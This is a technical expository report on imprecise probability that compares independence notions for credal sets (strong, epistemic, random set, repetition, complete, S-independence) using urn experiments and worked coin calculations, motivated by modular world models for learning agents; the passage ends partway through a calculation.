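# Independence Concepts for Imprecise Probabilities and the Building of Modular World Models

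## What a credal set is and why independence splits into several notions

Imprecise probability represents a state of belief by a set of probability distributions, where the standard theory uses a single one. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use such sets when the evidence does not single out one probability. Some AI alignment researchers also use them to describe an agent in a world too complicated for it to model in full. With a single distribution, independence lets a modeller build a large model out of small ones. Its several textbook definitions are equivalent in that case, but not for a set of distributions.

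### One coin, many distributions

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a nonnegative number, and the numbers add up to one. For a coin, the chance of heads determines the whole distribution, since the chance of tails is one minus the chance of heads. The expectation of a quantity is its average weighted by probability. A bet on a fair coin that wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails has an expectation of 10 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

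Suppose an agent has reason to believe that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.5, but no reason to prefer one value in that range to another. Its belief is the set of all distributions whose chance of heads is at least 0.4 and at most 0.5. This is a *credal set*, a set of distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains every weighted average of any two of its members). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member has a fully definite opinion and the committee as a whole represents the agent.

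Over this set, the expectation of the bet ranges from 1, when the chance of heads is 0.4, to 2.5. These are the bet's *lower expectation* and *upper expectation*; much of the literature uses "prevision" for "expectation". Lower and upper probabilities are a special case. A ticket that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails has a lower expectation of 0.4 and an upper expectation of 0.5, which are the lower and upper probabilities of heads. These can be read as prices, where the agent will buy the ticket for 0.4 or less, sell it for 0.5 or more, and do neither in between.

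Unlike ordinary expectations, lower expectations are not additive. The ticket on heads has a lower expectation of 0.4 and the matching ticket on tails has one of 0.5, which sum to 0.9, yet the two tickets together always pay exactly 1. The sum falls short because the two minimums come from different members of the set. Separate bounds on each ticket therefore leave out how their expectations vary together across the set.

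The agent learns from evidence by conditioning each member of the set separately and collecting the results, dropping any member that gave the evidence probability zero. Suppose a camera reads the landed coin correctly nine times out of ten, and it reads heads. A member that gave heads probability p now gives it 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). This takes 0.4 to about 0.857 and 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent's new range for heads is [0.857, 0.9].

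### How independence assembles a model from parts

With two coins X and Y, a *joint distribution* gives a probability to each of the four combinations of outcomes. Summing over the outcomes of Y yields the *marginal* distribution of X, which describes X alone. (The marginal of a credal set is the set of its members' marginals.)

Marginal probabilities do not determine a joint distribution. If both coins are fair, the probability of two heads can still be anything from 0, where the coins always land on opposite sides, to 0.5, where they always match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that if two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). The marginals alone cannot narrow this range. If the coins are judged independent, the joint distribution is the product of the marginals, so two heads have probability 0.5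 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other combinations are calculated in the same way.

A *Bayesian network* extends this to many variables. It is a directed graph in which each variable has a local table: its distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. The graph encodes the judgement that, once the parents' values are known, a variable is independent of everything else that does not lie downstream of it. The joint is then the product of the local tables:

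p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A storm may block a road, and a blocked road may delay a delivery. The storm has probability 0.2. The road is blocked with probability 0.5 in a storm and 0.1 otherwise, and the delivery is late with probability 0.8 if the road is blocked and 0.2 otherwise. The probability of a storm, a blocked road and a late delivery together is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, and summing over all the cases gives a late delivery a probability of 0.308. These five numbers specify the full joint distribution, which would otherwise require seven. With twenty yes-or-no variables in such a chain, 39 numbers are enough, instead of more than a million.

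For an agent that learns its model piece by piece, being able to learn each table from a different source matters more than the saving. Weather records can supply the first table, the highway authority's records the second and the courier's the third, so nobody needs data on all three variables at once. Quaeghebeur (2026), in the summer-school lectures *Imprecise probability foundations*, describes this as one of two ways to obtain a joint. The modeller learns the marginals and conditionals directly, then uses independence assumptions to combine them into the joint. This works only if people can assume independence before they have the joint, which is why De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Independent Natural Extension*, think it matters that people can judge independence for themselves.

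The standard is high because the local tables and the judgements in the graph fix exactly one joint distribution, and the local tables can be recovered from it unchanged.

### Three equations that stop agreeing

For a single distribution one can define the independence of X and Y by any of three equations, each of which must hold for all outcomes x and y:

1. p(x, y) = p(x)p(y)
2. p(x | y) = p(x)
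3. p(y | x) = p(y)

Dividing the first by p(y) gives the second, and dividing it by p(x) gives the third. It therefore makes no difference which one the modeller has in mind, apart from some subtleties about outcomes of probability zero.

With a credal set, we can require an equation to hold for every member of the set or for the lower and upper expectations, which represent the belief as a whole. Equation 1 most naturally applies to the members. Equations 2 and 3 are about how learning affects belief, so an agent whose belief is a set will most naturally check them against its lower and upper expectations. Two coins, each with a chance of heads in [0.4, 0.5], are enough to show that the equations are then no longer equivalent.

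Under equation 1, two independent coins that each have a 0.4 chance of heads both land heads with probability 0.16. If each has a 0.5 chance, the probability is 0.25. Each of these joint distributions factorises, but their even mixture does not. The mixture gives two heads a probability of 0.205, while each coin has a 0.45 chance of heads, and 0.45 × 0.45 is 0.2025. Any convex set that contains the two joint distributions also contains this mixture. The gap is small because the range of chances is narrow. With chances of 1/3 and 2/3, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mixture gives two heads a probability of 5/18, where independence requires 1/4.

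Equation 2 still holds for the bounds after mixing. Under the mixture, the chance of heads for X is 0.456 if Y lands heads and 0.445 if Y lands tails, and both values lie inside [0.4, 0.5]. The conditional chances also stay in this range throughout the set of all independent joints with chances in the range and all mixtures of these. Conditioning on Y only changes the weights in a mixture, so the bounds on X stay at 0.4 and 0.5 whether Y lands heads or tails. By symmetry, equation 3 also holds, even though many members of the set violate equation 1.

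Equation 2 can also hold when equation 3 fails. Let Y have a chance of heads in [0.4, 0.5], and let X have a chance of heads in [0.4, 0.5] after either result of Y, where the two values may differ. Learning Y does not change the bounds on X, so equation 2 holds. One member of the credal set has Y at 0.4, X at 0.4 after heads and X at 0.5 after tails. If X lands heads, Bayes' rule lowers this member's chance that Y landed heads to 0.16/0.46, or about 0.348. A different member's chance rises to about 0.556. Learning X therefore widens the range for Y from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.348, 0.556], so equation 3 fails. Y is irrelevant to X even though X is relevant to Y, which no single distribution allows when all outcomes have positive probability.

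De Cooman and colleagues connect equation 1 with the formal tradition that goes back to Kolmogorov, and the other two with the subjective tradition of Bruno de Finetti and, in AI, Judea Pearl. When beliefs were single distributions, the choice between these traditions was philosophical. For credal sets, the choice changes the numerical results, because mutual irrelevance is a property of the whole set and one cannot detect it by inspecting the members one at a time.

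*Concept splintering in Imprecise Probability*, a short LessWrong note by the user "self-embedded agent", uses "concept splintering" to describe how definitions that are equivalent in one theory often stop being equivalent in a more general one. Its first example is independence. It labels equation 1 "strong" or "aleatoric" independence (aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty due to chance in the world) and equations 2 and 3 "irrelevance". This division is broadly right, but the first label covers two different things. As the mixture showed, a convex set cannot satisfy equation 1 in every member once both coins' chances vary. To get factorisation, we must either give up convexity or settle for a set whose members are mixtures of factorising joints, and the literature has separate names for these two options.

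The note's second example is symmetry. Swapping heads and tails maps a credal set with chances of heads in [0.4, 0.6] onto itself, although the fair coin is the only member that the swap leaves unchanged. An agent with this set has no reason to favour heads over tails. An agent that requires every member to be symmetric believes that the coin is fair, which is a much stronger opinion.

### Why an agent might hold a set, and what one prior would cost

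A single distribution does not easily distinguish those two agents. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 both after a hundred balanced tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. A credal set can shrink to the single value 0.5 in the first case and spread over [0, 1] in the second. This difference can affect choices. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires it to be less likely. Lower expectations support both, since they are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

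The other reason is the world's complexity. A Bayesian agent starts from a class of hypotheses, and the guarantees that it will learn usually assume that one of them is true. This assumption is hard to defend for an agent that is part of its own environment because, as Vanessa Kosoy put it on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent that reasons about itself cannot have a perfect model of itself. (Kosoy is one of the two originators of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents based on a generalisation of credal sets.) A set of distributions can describe part of such a world and leave the rest open. Kosoy (2017) gives the example of a sequence of bits that come in pairs, where the second bit of each pair copies the first, while the first may follow any rule, however complicated. An agent can take as its belief the set of all distributions that respect the copying, which predicts the second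 bit of each pair with certainty once the first is known but makes no prediction about the first.

A Bayesian can respond to the coin example by putting a prior over the unknown chance of heads. A uniform prior on [0.4, 0.5] averages to a chance of 0.45 for the next toss, which gives the agent the convenience of a single distribution again. The prior also preserves the difference between the tossed and the untossed coin, because an agent with little evidence will shift its estimate further after each new toss. This is a good reply, and it is enough for many purposes. But the averaged distribution still treats the next toss exactly as it would treat a coin known to have chance 0.45, so it cannot justify a preference for the known coin. This is a drawback only if one finds that preference reasonable.

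A problem that is harder to dismiss arises when the prior excludes the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism on LessWrong, describes an agent that assumes independent tosses with a fixed unknown bias and gives every bias equal weight. After s heads in n tosses, this agent gives the next head a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the sequence alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is tolerable. If it runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. After the first seven tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of 6/9, just as eight tails in a row begin. The error recurs at the end of every run, and each time it takes longer to correct. A wider prior could include this sequence, but any prior that an agent can compute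 with will leave others out. A credal set of coin biases would not predict the runs either. Credal sets help when the agent knows some regularity, like the copied bits, and can leave the rest unspecified.

One drawback of credal sets is that an agent that starts with the range [0, 1] stays there. In the camera example, a prior chance of 0 remains 0 and a prior chance of 1 remains 1, so the range is still [0, 1] after any number of readings. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* gives this failure to learn as one reason to reject such beliefs. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book shaped the modern theory, was less troubled, and pointed out that an agent can still learn from a prior range close to [0, 1]. For example, if the range starts at [0.01, 0.99] and three cameras with independent errors all read heads, the lower bound rises to 0.88. But it is hard to justify starting at 0.01 rather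 than 0.001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has only a pragmatic answer, that a model of belief should be as complicated as the task requires.

Adam Elga objected to credal sets because of the decisions they allow. If a coin's probability of heads ranges over [0, 1], a bet that loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails has an expectation anywhere between −10 and 15, and so does the reverse bet. An agent that considers the bets one at a time may refuse both, though together they win 5 for certain. Elga concluded that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid this, but conceded the point when critics produced a rule that does. The tickets on heads and tails pose the same problem, which can arise whenever an agent evaluates the parts of its world model separately.

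An agent that accepts these drawbacks can replace each number in the three tables for the storm, the road and the delivery with a range, since each table rests on limited data. The graph still records which variables are independent given which others, but "independent" now has several meanings, and the tables do not determine whether the unknown chance in one may vary freely while the unknown chance in another stays fixed. Choosing mutual irrelevance is still not enough to determine the joint model. De Cooman and colleagues show that, for given credal sets, infinitely many joint models generally satisfy it, whereas single distributions would allow exactly one. If each part of a world model is a credal set, what must the agent add before the parts determine a whole?

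## Choosing an independence judgement

The agent has to add a judgement about how the parts are connected and a rule for choosing one of the many joint models that fit that judgement. The usual rule is to take the largest joint credal set that has the right marginals and satisfies the judgement, since a smaller one would exclude distributions that the agent has no reason to exclude. Choosing the judgement is harder, and depends on what the agent knows about the process behind the two outcomes. *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) illustrates this by matching notions of independence to experiments with urns.

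In the basic experiment, each of two urns holds ten balls. The first has 5 red balls, 2 white balls and 3 of unknown colour, and the second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 of unknown colour. The agent knows only that each unknown ball is red or white. Someone takes one ball from each urn. X is the colour of the first ball and Y is the colour of the second. The component M_X contains every distribution in which red has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and M_Y every distribution in which red has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The experiments differ in who fills the urns, who chooses the balls, and what may depend on what.

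### No knowledge of the link

Suppose the agent has no idea how the person chooses the balls. The balls in each urn might carry the numbers 1 to 10, and the person might pick one number at random and take the ball with that number from both urns. The colours could then go together in almost any way. The agent knows something about each urn and nothing about the pair, which is *unknown interaction*:

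M = {p : the marginal of p for X is in M_X, and its marginal for Y is in M_Y}

One member of this set gives probability 0.5 to two red balls and 0.5 to two white ones. Another gives 0.5 to red then white and 0.5 to white then red. If the first ball is red, the second is certainly red under the first distribution and certainly white under the second, so the agent's probability range for a red second ball widens from [0.3, 0.7] to [0, 1]. A white first ball has the same effect. This is an extreme case of *dilation*, in which the bounds widen whatever is observed.

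Unknown interaction does not generalise ordinary independence, because it leaves a range of joint distributions even when each marginal is a single distribution, as the two fair coins showed. In terms of bets, the agent has judged only bets on one ball at a time, and it accepts a bet on the pair only if that bet follows from those judgements.

### Judgements about learning

Now add a third urn, about which the agent knows exactly what it knows about the second, although the unknown balls in the two may have different colours. Someone draws a ball at random from the first urn. If it is red, the next ball comes from the second urn, and if it is white, from the third. The first colour clearly affects the second, but the agent has the same opinion of both urns, so learning the first colour leaves its beliefs about the second where they were. X is *epistemically irrelevant* to Y if, for every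 value x,

{p(· | x) : p in M} = M_Y

Equivalently, for closed convex sets, learning x leaves the lower and upper expectations of every quantity that depends on Y alone unchanged. The largest joint model that fits is the *irrelevant product*, which consists of all distributions of the form

p(x, y) = p_X(x) · q_x(y), with p_X in M_X and every q_x in M_Y

The subscript on q lets the distribution of Y differ from one value of X to another. For example, the first urn might hold 8 red balls, the second 7 and the third 3. The chance of a red second ball is then 0.7 after a red first ball and 0.3 after a white one, but the agent does not know this and cannot use it.

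The second colour, however, is informative about the first. With these contents, a red second ball raises the probability that the first was red from 0.8 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.903. Over the whole set, the agent's probability range for a red first ball widens from [0.5, 0.8] to [0.3, 0.903].

*Epistemic independence* is irrelevance in both directions, and the largest joint model that satisfies it is the *independent natural extension*, the intersection of the two irrelevant products. Suppose the agent knows only two things about the draws in its urn experiment. The chance of a red second ball is between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the first colour, and the chance of a red first ball is between 0.5 and 0.8 whatever the second colour. One distribution that meets these conditions gives red-red, red-white, white-red and white-white the probabilities 28/59, 12/59, 7/59 and 12/59. The chance of a red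 second ball is then 0.7 after red and about 0.37 after white. The draws may therefore interact physically, as long as the chances stay within the bounds.

This experiment is less concrete than the others because Couso and colleagues stipulate the bounds without describing a way to draw balls that would produce them. In practice, the judgement is more likely to come from a person, such as an expert who says that learning about one variable would not change her bets on the other.

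### Blank balls and a painter

*Random set independence* applies when chance determines part of the outcome and something unknown determines the rest. Suppose the balls of unknown colour are blank. Someone draws a ball at random from each urn, with no connection between the draws, and then paints any blank ball red or white by a procedure the agent knows nothing about.

The agent does know the chances of drawing a red, a white or a blank ball. They are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the first urn and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the second. A *mass function* m records this by giving probability to sets of outcomes. The first urn's 0.3 goes to the set {red, white}, meaning that the ball will be one or the other and the agent can say no more. Random set independence multiplies the masses:

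m(A × B) = m_X(A) · m_Y(B)

Both balls are blank with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and in that case the painter may match the colours, make them differ or toss a coin. The joint credal set contains every distribution that the painter's choices can produce. This notion applies only when each component's credal set comes from a mass function, that is, when its lower probabilities form a belief function.

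It also fails the test of irrelevance. If the painter always paints a blank ball to match the other ball, and paints both red when both are blank, then the probability that the second ball is red given that the first is red is 0.56/0.71, or about 0.789. This is above the original upper limit of 0.7.

Destercke, in *Independence concepts in evidence theory*, remarks that random set independence has no clear interpretation within imprecise probability and that people use it mainly for practical reasons. The painting story does supply a mechanism, and Destercke's variations on it connect this notion to the others. If each urn has its own painter, who follows a fixed random procedure and never looks at the other ball, the result is strong independence, which the next experiment also leads to. If the painter for the first urn may look at the colour of the second ball, but the other painter may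 not look back, the second colour is epistemically irrelevant to the first. The agent does not know how the first painter uses the second ball's colour, so it learns nothing about the first ball from seeing the second, even though the painter may use that colour when painting the first.

### Judgements about chance

Now let the colours be fixed from the start, and let separate people fill the urns without consulting each other. Someone then draws from each urn at random, with no connection between the draws. The chance of any pair of colours is a product, though the agent does not know which product. *Strong independence* collects all the possibilities and their mixtures:

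M = convex hull of {p_X · p_Y : p_X in M_X, p_Y in M_Y}

Couso and colleagues list the conditions this model requires. Each outcome comes from a random experiment with one definite but unknown distribution, that distribution lies in the component, and the experiments are stochastically independent. The agent must also know of no link between the two distributions that would rule out some combinations. The resulting set has four extreme points here, one for each pairing of the first urn's extremes (5 or 8 red balls) with the second's (3 or 7). Strong independence implies epistemic independence, so learning one colour leaves the probability bounds on the other unchanged.

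The condition about links is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent learns that the seven balls of unknown colour, across both urns, all have the same colour. The draws are as unconnected as before, but the urns must now contain either 8 and 7 red balls or 5 and 3, respectively. The probability of a white ball followed by a red one is then either 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 or 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, whereas strong independence would allow anything from 0.06 to 0.35. Under this weaker condition, which Couso and colleagues call *independence in the selection*, every extreme point of the joint model factorises, but some products may be missing. It even permits a case where all twenty balls are known to be the same colour, either red or white, so that the colour of one drawn ball reveals the colour of the other.

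A link of a special kind gives *repetition independence*. Take two urns that both match the description of the first one, with 5 red, 2 white and 3 unknown balls, and suppose that they hold the same number of red balls. Someone draws from each at random. There is now one unknown distribution, used twice:

M = convex hull of {p · p : p in M_X}

If both urns hold the same number of red balls, white followed by red has probability 0.25, 0.24, 0.21 or 0.16, depending on whether that number is 5, 6, 7 or 8. Strong independence would allow probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4. A shared but unknown composition is the usual situation in statistics, where someone repeats an experiment to learn about its unknown distribution.

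Repetition independence also implies epistemic independence, so a red first ball does not change the agent's range for the second, although one would expect it to be evidence that both urns are rich in red. The agent has no opinion about which composition is more likely, so its range for each is [0, 1]. Evidence cannot change that range, as in the camera example. Mutual irrelevance can therefore be a sign of extreme ignorance as well as of unconnected outcomes.

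*Complete independence* drops the mixtures and requires every distribution in the set to factorise. The largest such set with the given components is

M = {p_X · p_Y : p_X in M_X, p_Y in M_Y}

The 1999 paper has no urn experiment for complete independence, but the one for strong independence can be used instead. The first urn has four possible compositions and the second has five, so there are twenty pairs. If the components list only those compositions, complete independence keeps only the twenty product distributions. A proper mixture of them would describe the actual chances only if someone had held a lottery to decide how to fill both urns.

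### Two further notions and some clashing names

Isaac Levi defined *confirmational irrelevance* by requiring the set of conditional distributions to equal the unconditional set. For closed convex sets, this is the same as epistemic irrelevance. Vladimir Kuznetsov started from interval arithmetic. X and Y are *Kuznetsov independent* if, for all quantities f(X) and g(Y), the range of expectations of f(X)g(Y) equals the product of the ranges for f(X) and g(Y). De Cooman and colleagues prove that the joint model from strong independence has this property and that the independent natural extension in general does not. In his review *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, Cozman calls Kuznetsov independence a natural generalisation of the product rule but finds it hard to imagine a justification in terms of behaviour.

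The meaning of "strong independence" varies between papers. Cozman uses it for any credal set whose extreme points factorise, which Couso and colleagues call independence in the selection. The urns with seven balls of one unknown colour are therefore strongly independent in Cozman's sense but not in Couso and colleagues' sense. This report uses the narrower sense, which requires all products to be present. Walley's book calls the resulting joint the type-1 product and the joint for repetition independence the type-2 product. De Campos and Moral number their concepts differently in a 1995 paper, using "type 2" for factorising extreme points. Cozman calls complete independence "strict" in the school text and "complete" in the journal version, *Sets of probability distributions, independence, and convexity* (2012).

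### Is there a true distribution?

Strong independence fits the urns because their compositions fix the chances, so the credal set lists the candidates for the true distribution. This is the *sensitivity analysis* reading of imprecise probability, in which one works out the answer under every candidate and reports the range. On the *behavioural* reading, which Walley developed, a credal set summarises the prices at which the agent would buy and sell bets, and there need not be a true distribution. Independence then means that learning either X or Y would not change the agent's prices for bets on the other.

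De Cooman and colleagues argue for the behavioural reading by considering what an expert tells a modeller. The expert says that learning about one variable would not change her beliefs about the other. She usually knows little about ideal probabilities, and she has not claimed that a true joint distribution exists or that it factorises. A modeller who imposes strong independence adds those claims on her behalf, and may then draw conclusions stronger than any she would accept. De Cooman and colleagues suspect that strong independence is popular partly out of habit, because people carried the product rule over to sets of probabilities somewhat uncritically, and partly because tools for handling the alternative were lacking.

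Couso, Moral and Walley disagreed on this point. All three recommended strong independence for two random experiments that are stochastically independent, but they differed on cases where no chance process is evident. Walley expected the epistemic notions to be the most widely useful there, while Couso and Moral thought that strong independence still applied as long as causally unrelated physical procedures produced the two values. Their view has some force. In the urn example, the joint distribution with probabilities in 59ths makes the chance of a red second ball depend on the first, and an agent that knows the draws took place in different cities with no common cause seems to have a reason to exclude it. But that reason assumes that there are chances, which the behavioural reading does not. All three conceded that nobody had a behavioural justification for strong independence without assuming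 underlying stochastic independence.

Cozman reviews later attempts to supply one. The most interesting, which Cozman and the team of Moral and Cano found separately around 2000, requires epistemic independence to last when the agent learns more about one variable alone. In the earlier example of two coins whose chances of heads lie in [0.4, 0.5], one member of the independent natural extension gives two tails a probability of 1/3 and each of the other three results 2/9. Suppose the agent learns that the second coin's chance of heads is exactly 4/9 and deletes every member that gives a different value. This member remains, and it gives the second coin a chance of heads of 1/2 after heads on the first and 2/5 after tails. Learning about the second coin alone has therefore made the first coin relevant to it. The theorem is that strong independence, in Cozman's broader sense, holds exactly when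 epistemic independence remains after every such addition of information.

Cozman also gives the obvious reply that an agent learning something new about the second coin could narrow the component for that coin and rebuild the joint model with the same independence judgement, losing nothing. This reply seems right for a modular world model, provided the agent stores its components and its judgements separately. If it keeps only the joint model, it cannot rebuild, and the theorem becomes a real argument for strong independence.

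Cozman's own proposal replaces the true distribution with a judgement about long sequences. Suppose both observations are repeated indefinitely and the agent would not pay to reorder the results of either sequence. By a theorem that goes back to de Finetti, each distribution in the agent's credal set is then a mixture of products, with weights over pairs of biases. If every extreme point puts all its weight on a single pair, strong independence follows. However, the result depends mostly on this last condition, and an agent that satisfies it already treats its uncertainty as a list of definite pairs of biases, which is close to assuming unknown true chances.

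### Should a belief set be convex?

Strong independence also depends on the technical choice to include all mixtures. The mixture came close to factorising for the coins with chances of 0.4 and 0.5, but it is far from factorising with chances of 0.1 and 0.9. Two heads have probability 0.01 if both coins have a 0.1 chance of heads, and 0.81 if both have a 0.9 chance, so an even mixture gives 0.41, where independence requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under the mixture, heads on the first coin raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it suggests that both coins have a 0.9 chance of heads.

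Adding mixtures does no harm for many purposes. The expectation of a bet under a mixture lies between its expectations under the distributions being mixed, so adding mixtures to a set of distributions never changes its lower or upper expectations. An agent that only sets prices, or only compares options two at a time, behaves the same way with or without them. Levi, who saw early that convexity conflicts with factorisation, concluded that one may add mixtures whenever convenient. However, adding them to a component before forming the joint can change the joint's upper and lower expectations. In the experiment for repetition independence, a bet that pays 3 for red then white and 1 for two reds has an upper expectation of 1.12 if the urns must hold a whole number of red balls. Making the component convex first can allow a chance of 0.75, which raises the upper expectation to 1.125.

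Whether a set of distributions is convex can affect choices among three or more options. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli, who proposed in 1992 to give up convexity, compared three acts under two distributions. The acts have expected values of 3.125, about 3.56 and about 4.38 under one distribution, and 3.125, about 2.94 and about 1.88 under the other. The second act is not best under either distribution, but it is best under their even mixture, where its expected value is 3.25 and that of each other act is 3.125. Levi's own decision rule, *E-admissibility*, allows an agent to choose any option that is best according to at least one distribution in its set. An agent may therefore choose the second act if its set contains all mixtures of the two distributions, but not if it contains only the two themselves.

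For independence, this difference affects whether the agent will pay for information. Suppose each of the two coins has a bias of 0.1 or 0.9, and all four combinations are possible. The agent must stake one unit on heads or tails of the second coin, and for a fee of 0.1 it may look at the first coin and bet on the same side. If both biases are 0.9, betting on heads has an expectation of 0.8. Looking first has an expectation of 0.54 after the fee, since the coins match with probability 0.82. In each of the other three cases, one of the plain bets again has an expectation of 0.8, and looking has 0.54 or less. So if the agent's set contains only the four products, it should never pay. Adding the mixtures makes paying admissible, because under the even mixture of the two cases with equal biases, each plain bet has an expectation of 0 and looking still has 0.54.

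The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has proposed a test of independence based on decisions. If two quantities are independent, it is unreasonable to spend resources on learning one before making a decision that depends only on the other. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, give the example of a patient in a Brussels hospital, whose treatment should not wait for a paid report on the weather at the South Pole. They call the condition *S-independence* and prove that, for a single distribution, it is the same as ordinary independence. For a set of distributions, with E-admissibility as the decision rule, it holds exactly when every distribution in the set factorises, which is complete independence.

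The test cannot be reduced to comparing options in pairs. In the coin example, neither plain bet beats looking in all four cases, but in each case one of them does. The agent therefore rejects looking, even though it cannot tell which bet is better.

The test is persuasive only when the biases are unconnected. If the agent knew that the coins were either both at 0.1 or both at 0.9, every distribution in its set would still factorise, and E-admissibility would still forbid it to pay to look. But looking would have an expectation of 0.54 in both cases, while each plain bet would have an expectation of −0.8 in one of them, so refusing to look would be a poor choice for a cautious agent. Factorisation of every distribution in the set shows that the tosses are unconnected, but the agent's uncertainty about one coin may still be connected to its uncertainty about the other.

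Defenders of convex sets could once also argue that general sets had no foundation in preferences. Cozman reports that Seidenfeld and colleagues have since supplied one, with axioms for choices among several options that lead to sets of any shape. Cozman adds that convexity saves little computation once the extreme points factorise, and concludes that strong independence sits "uncomfortably" between epistemic and complete independence. On this view, strong independence is popular because people want both stochastic independence and convexity. This criticism seems fair as a matter of foundations, but an agent that needs only upper and lower expectations loses nothing by using strong independence.

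### Independence for choice functions

A *choice function* takes any finite set of options and returns those that the agent does not reject. Unlike any set of prices, it can represent the opinion that at least one of these bets is worth taking, but I cannot say which. Van Camp, Blackwell and Konek (2023), in *Independent natural extension for choice functions*, extend epistemic independence to choice functions. Learning about X must not change which sets of bets on Y the agent judges to contain a good one. They also require this for partial information, such as learning that X has one of two particular values out of a possible five.

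The paper adds a way to join components that hold such either-or opinions. It derives the least committal joint model in which learning about any group of variables leaves the agent's beliefs about any single other variable unchanged, and its formula yields the corresponding results for less expressive models. The paper left open whether the same formula also covers beliefs about several other variables at once.

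Van Camp and colleagues also show that epistemic independence and S-independence do not imply each other. An agent that knows nothing about two coins satisfies epistemic independence, because learning one result changes none of its beliefs about the other. But it fails Seidenfeld's test, because it cannot reject an offer to pay half a unit to see one coin before deciding on an even bet of one unit on the other. For the opposite case, their example is a factory that makes fair coins and coins whose bias towards heads is smaller than any positive number. Learning the type of coin changes whether the agent accepts an even bet on heads, yet the information is never worth a positive fee. Examples of this second kind need infinitesimal differences or events of probability zero. Under suitable continuity conditions, and if the agent is uncertain about X, S-independence implies complete independence,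 which implies epistemic independence.

### Questions to ask about the mechanism

The modeller can go down the following table and stop at the first "yes". When all the notions apply to the components, the joint models generally get larger from top to bottom. A modeller who is unsure of an answer should therefore move down, which makes the joint model less precise but does not exclude the truth.

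| Question | Notion if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Do both outcomes come from unconnected runs of one chance process, with the same unknown distribution? | Repetition independence |
| Do they come from unconnected chance processes whose unknown distributions are linked, so that some combinations are impossible? | Independence in the selection |
| Do they come from unconnected chance processes, with every combination of distributions possible? | Strong independence, or complete independence if the agent chooses among three or more options and should never pay for irrelevant information |
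| Without appeal to a chance process, would learning either outcome leave the agent's bounds on the other unchanged? | Epistemic independence |
| Does this hold in one direction only? | Epistemic irrelevance |
| Do unconnected draws with known chances narrow each outcome to a set, with an unknown process picking the final values? | Random set independence |
| Is the link between the outcomes entirely unknown? | Unknown interaction |

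## Joining two components: a worked calculation

The two coins from the first section, X and Y, each have a chance of heads in [0.4, 0.5], and every joint model for them is small enough to work out by hand. The probability that the coins match, with both landing heads or both tails, depends on the link between them as well as on their biases, so its bounds change with the independence judgement.

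Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, with X's result first. The coins match with probability a + d.

### Unknown interaction, random sets and one-way irrelevance

Under unknown interaction, a + b and a + c must lie in [0.4, 0.5], and nothing else constrains the joint distribution. Two fair coins that always match meet this condition, and so do two fair coins that always differ. The bounds on the probability of a match are therefore [0, 1], the same as if the agent knew nothing about the coins.

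Random set independence needs a mass function for each coin. Heads gets 0.4, tails gets 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the set {heads, tails}, like the blank balls in the urns. The lower bound counts only the cases that guarantee a match, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41. The upper bound leaves out only the cases that guarantee a mismatch, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60.

Now suppose that X is irrelevant to Y, with no judgement in the other direction. Let p be the chance of heads for X, and let q_H and q_T be the chances of heads for Y after X lands heads or tails. All three can take any value in [0.4, 0.5], and

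P(match) = p · q_H + (1 − p)(1 − q_T)

A match is least likely when Y is as unlikely as possible to match either result of X, so q_H is 0.4 and q_T is 0.5. The formula then becomes 0.5 − 0.1p, which has a minimum of 0.45 at p = 0.5. A match is most likely when q_H is 0.5 and q_T is 0.4. The formula then becomes 0.6 − 0.1p, which has a maximum of 0.56 at p = 0.4. The bounds on the probability of a match are therefore [0.45, 0.56].

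This joint credal set has eight extreme points, one for each way of setting p, q_H and q_T to 0.4 or 0.5. Only the four with q_H = q_T factorise. Destercke finds the same split for a pair of urns.

### Mutual irrelevance and its six extreme points

Epistemic independence also requires that Y be irrelevant to X. This gives four conditions, one for each coin after each result of the other, and they are easiest to handle as ratios. After X lands heads, the chance of heads for Y is a/(a + b), which lies in [0.4, 0.5] exactly when b is between 1 and 1.5 times a. The full list is:

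- a ≤ b ≤ 1.5a (Y after heads on X)
- c ≤ d ≤ 1.5c (Y after tails on X)
- a ≤ c ≤ 1.5a (X after heads on Y)
- b ≤ d ≤ 1.5b (X after tails on Y)

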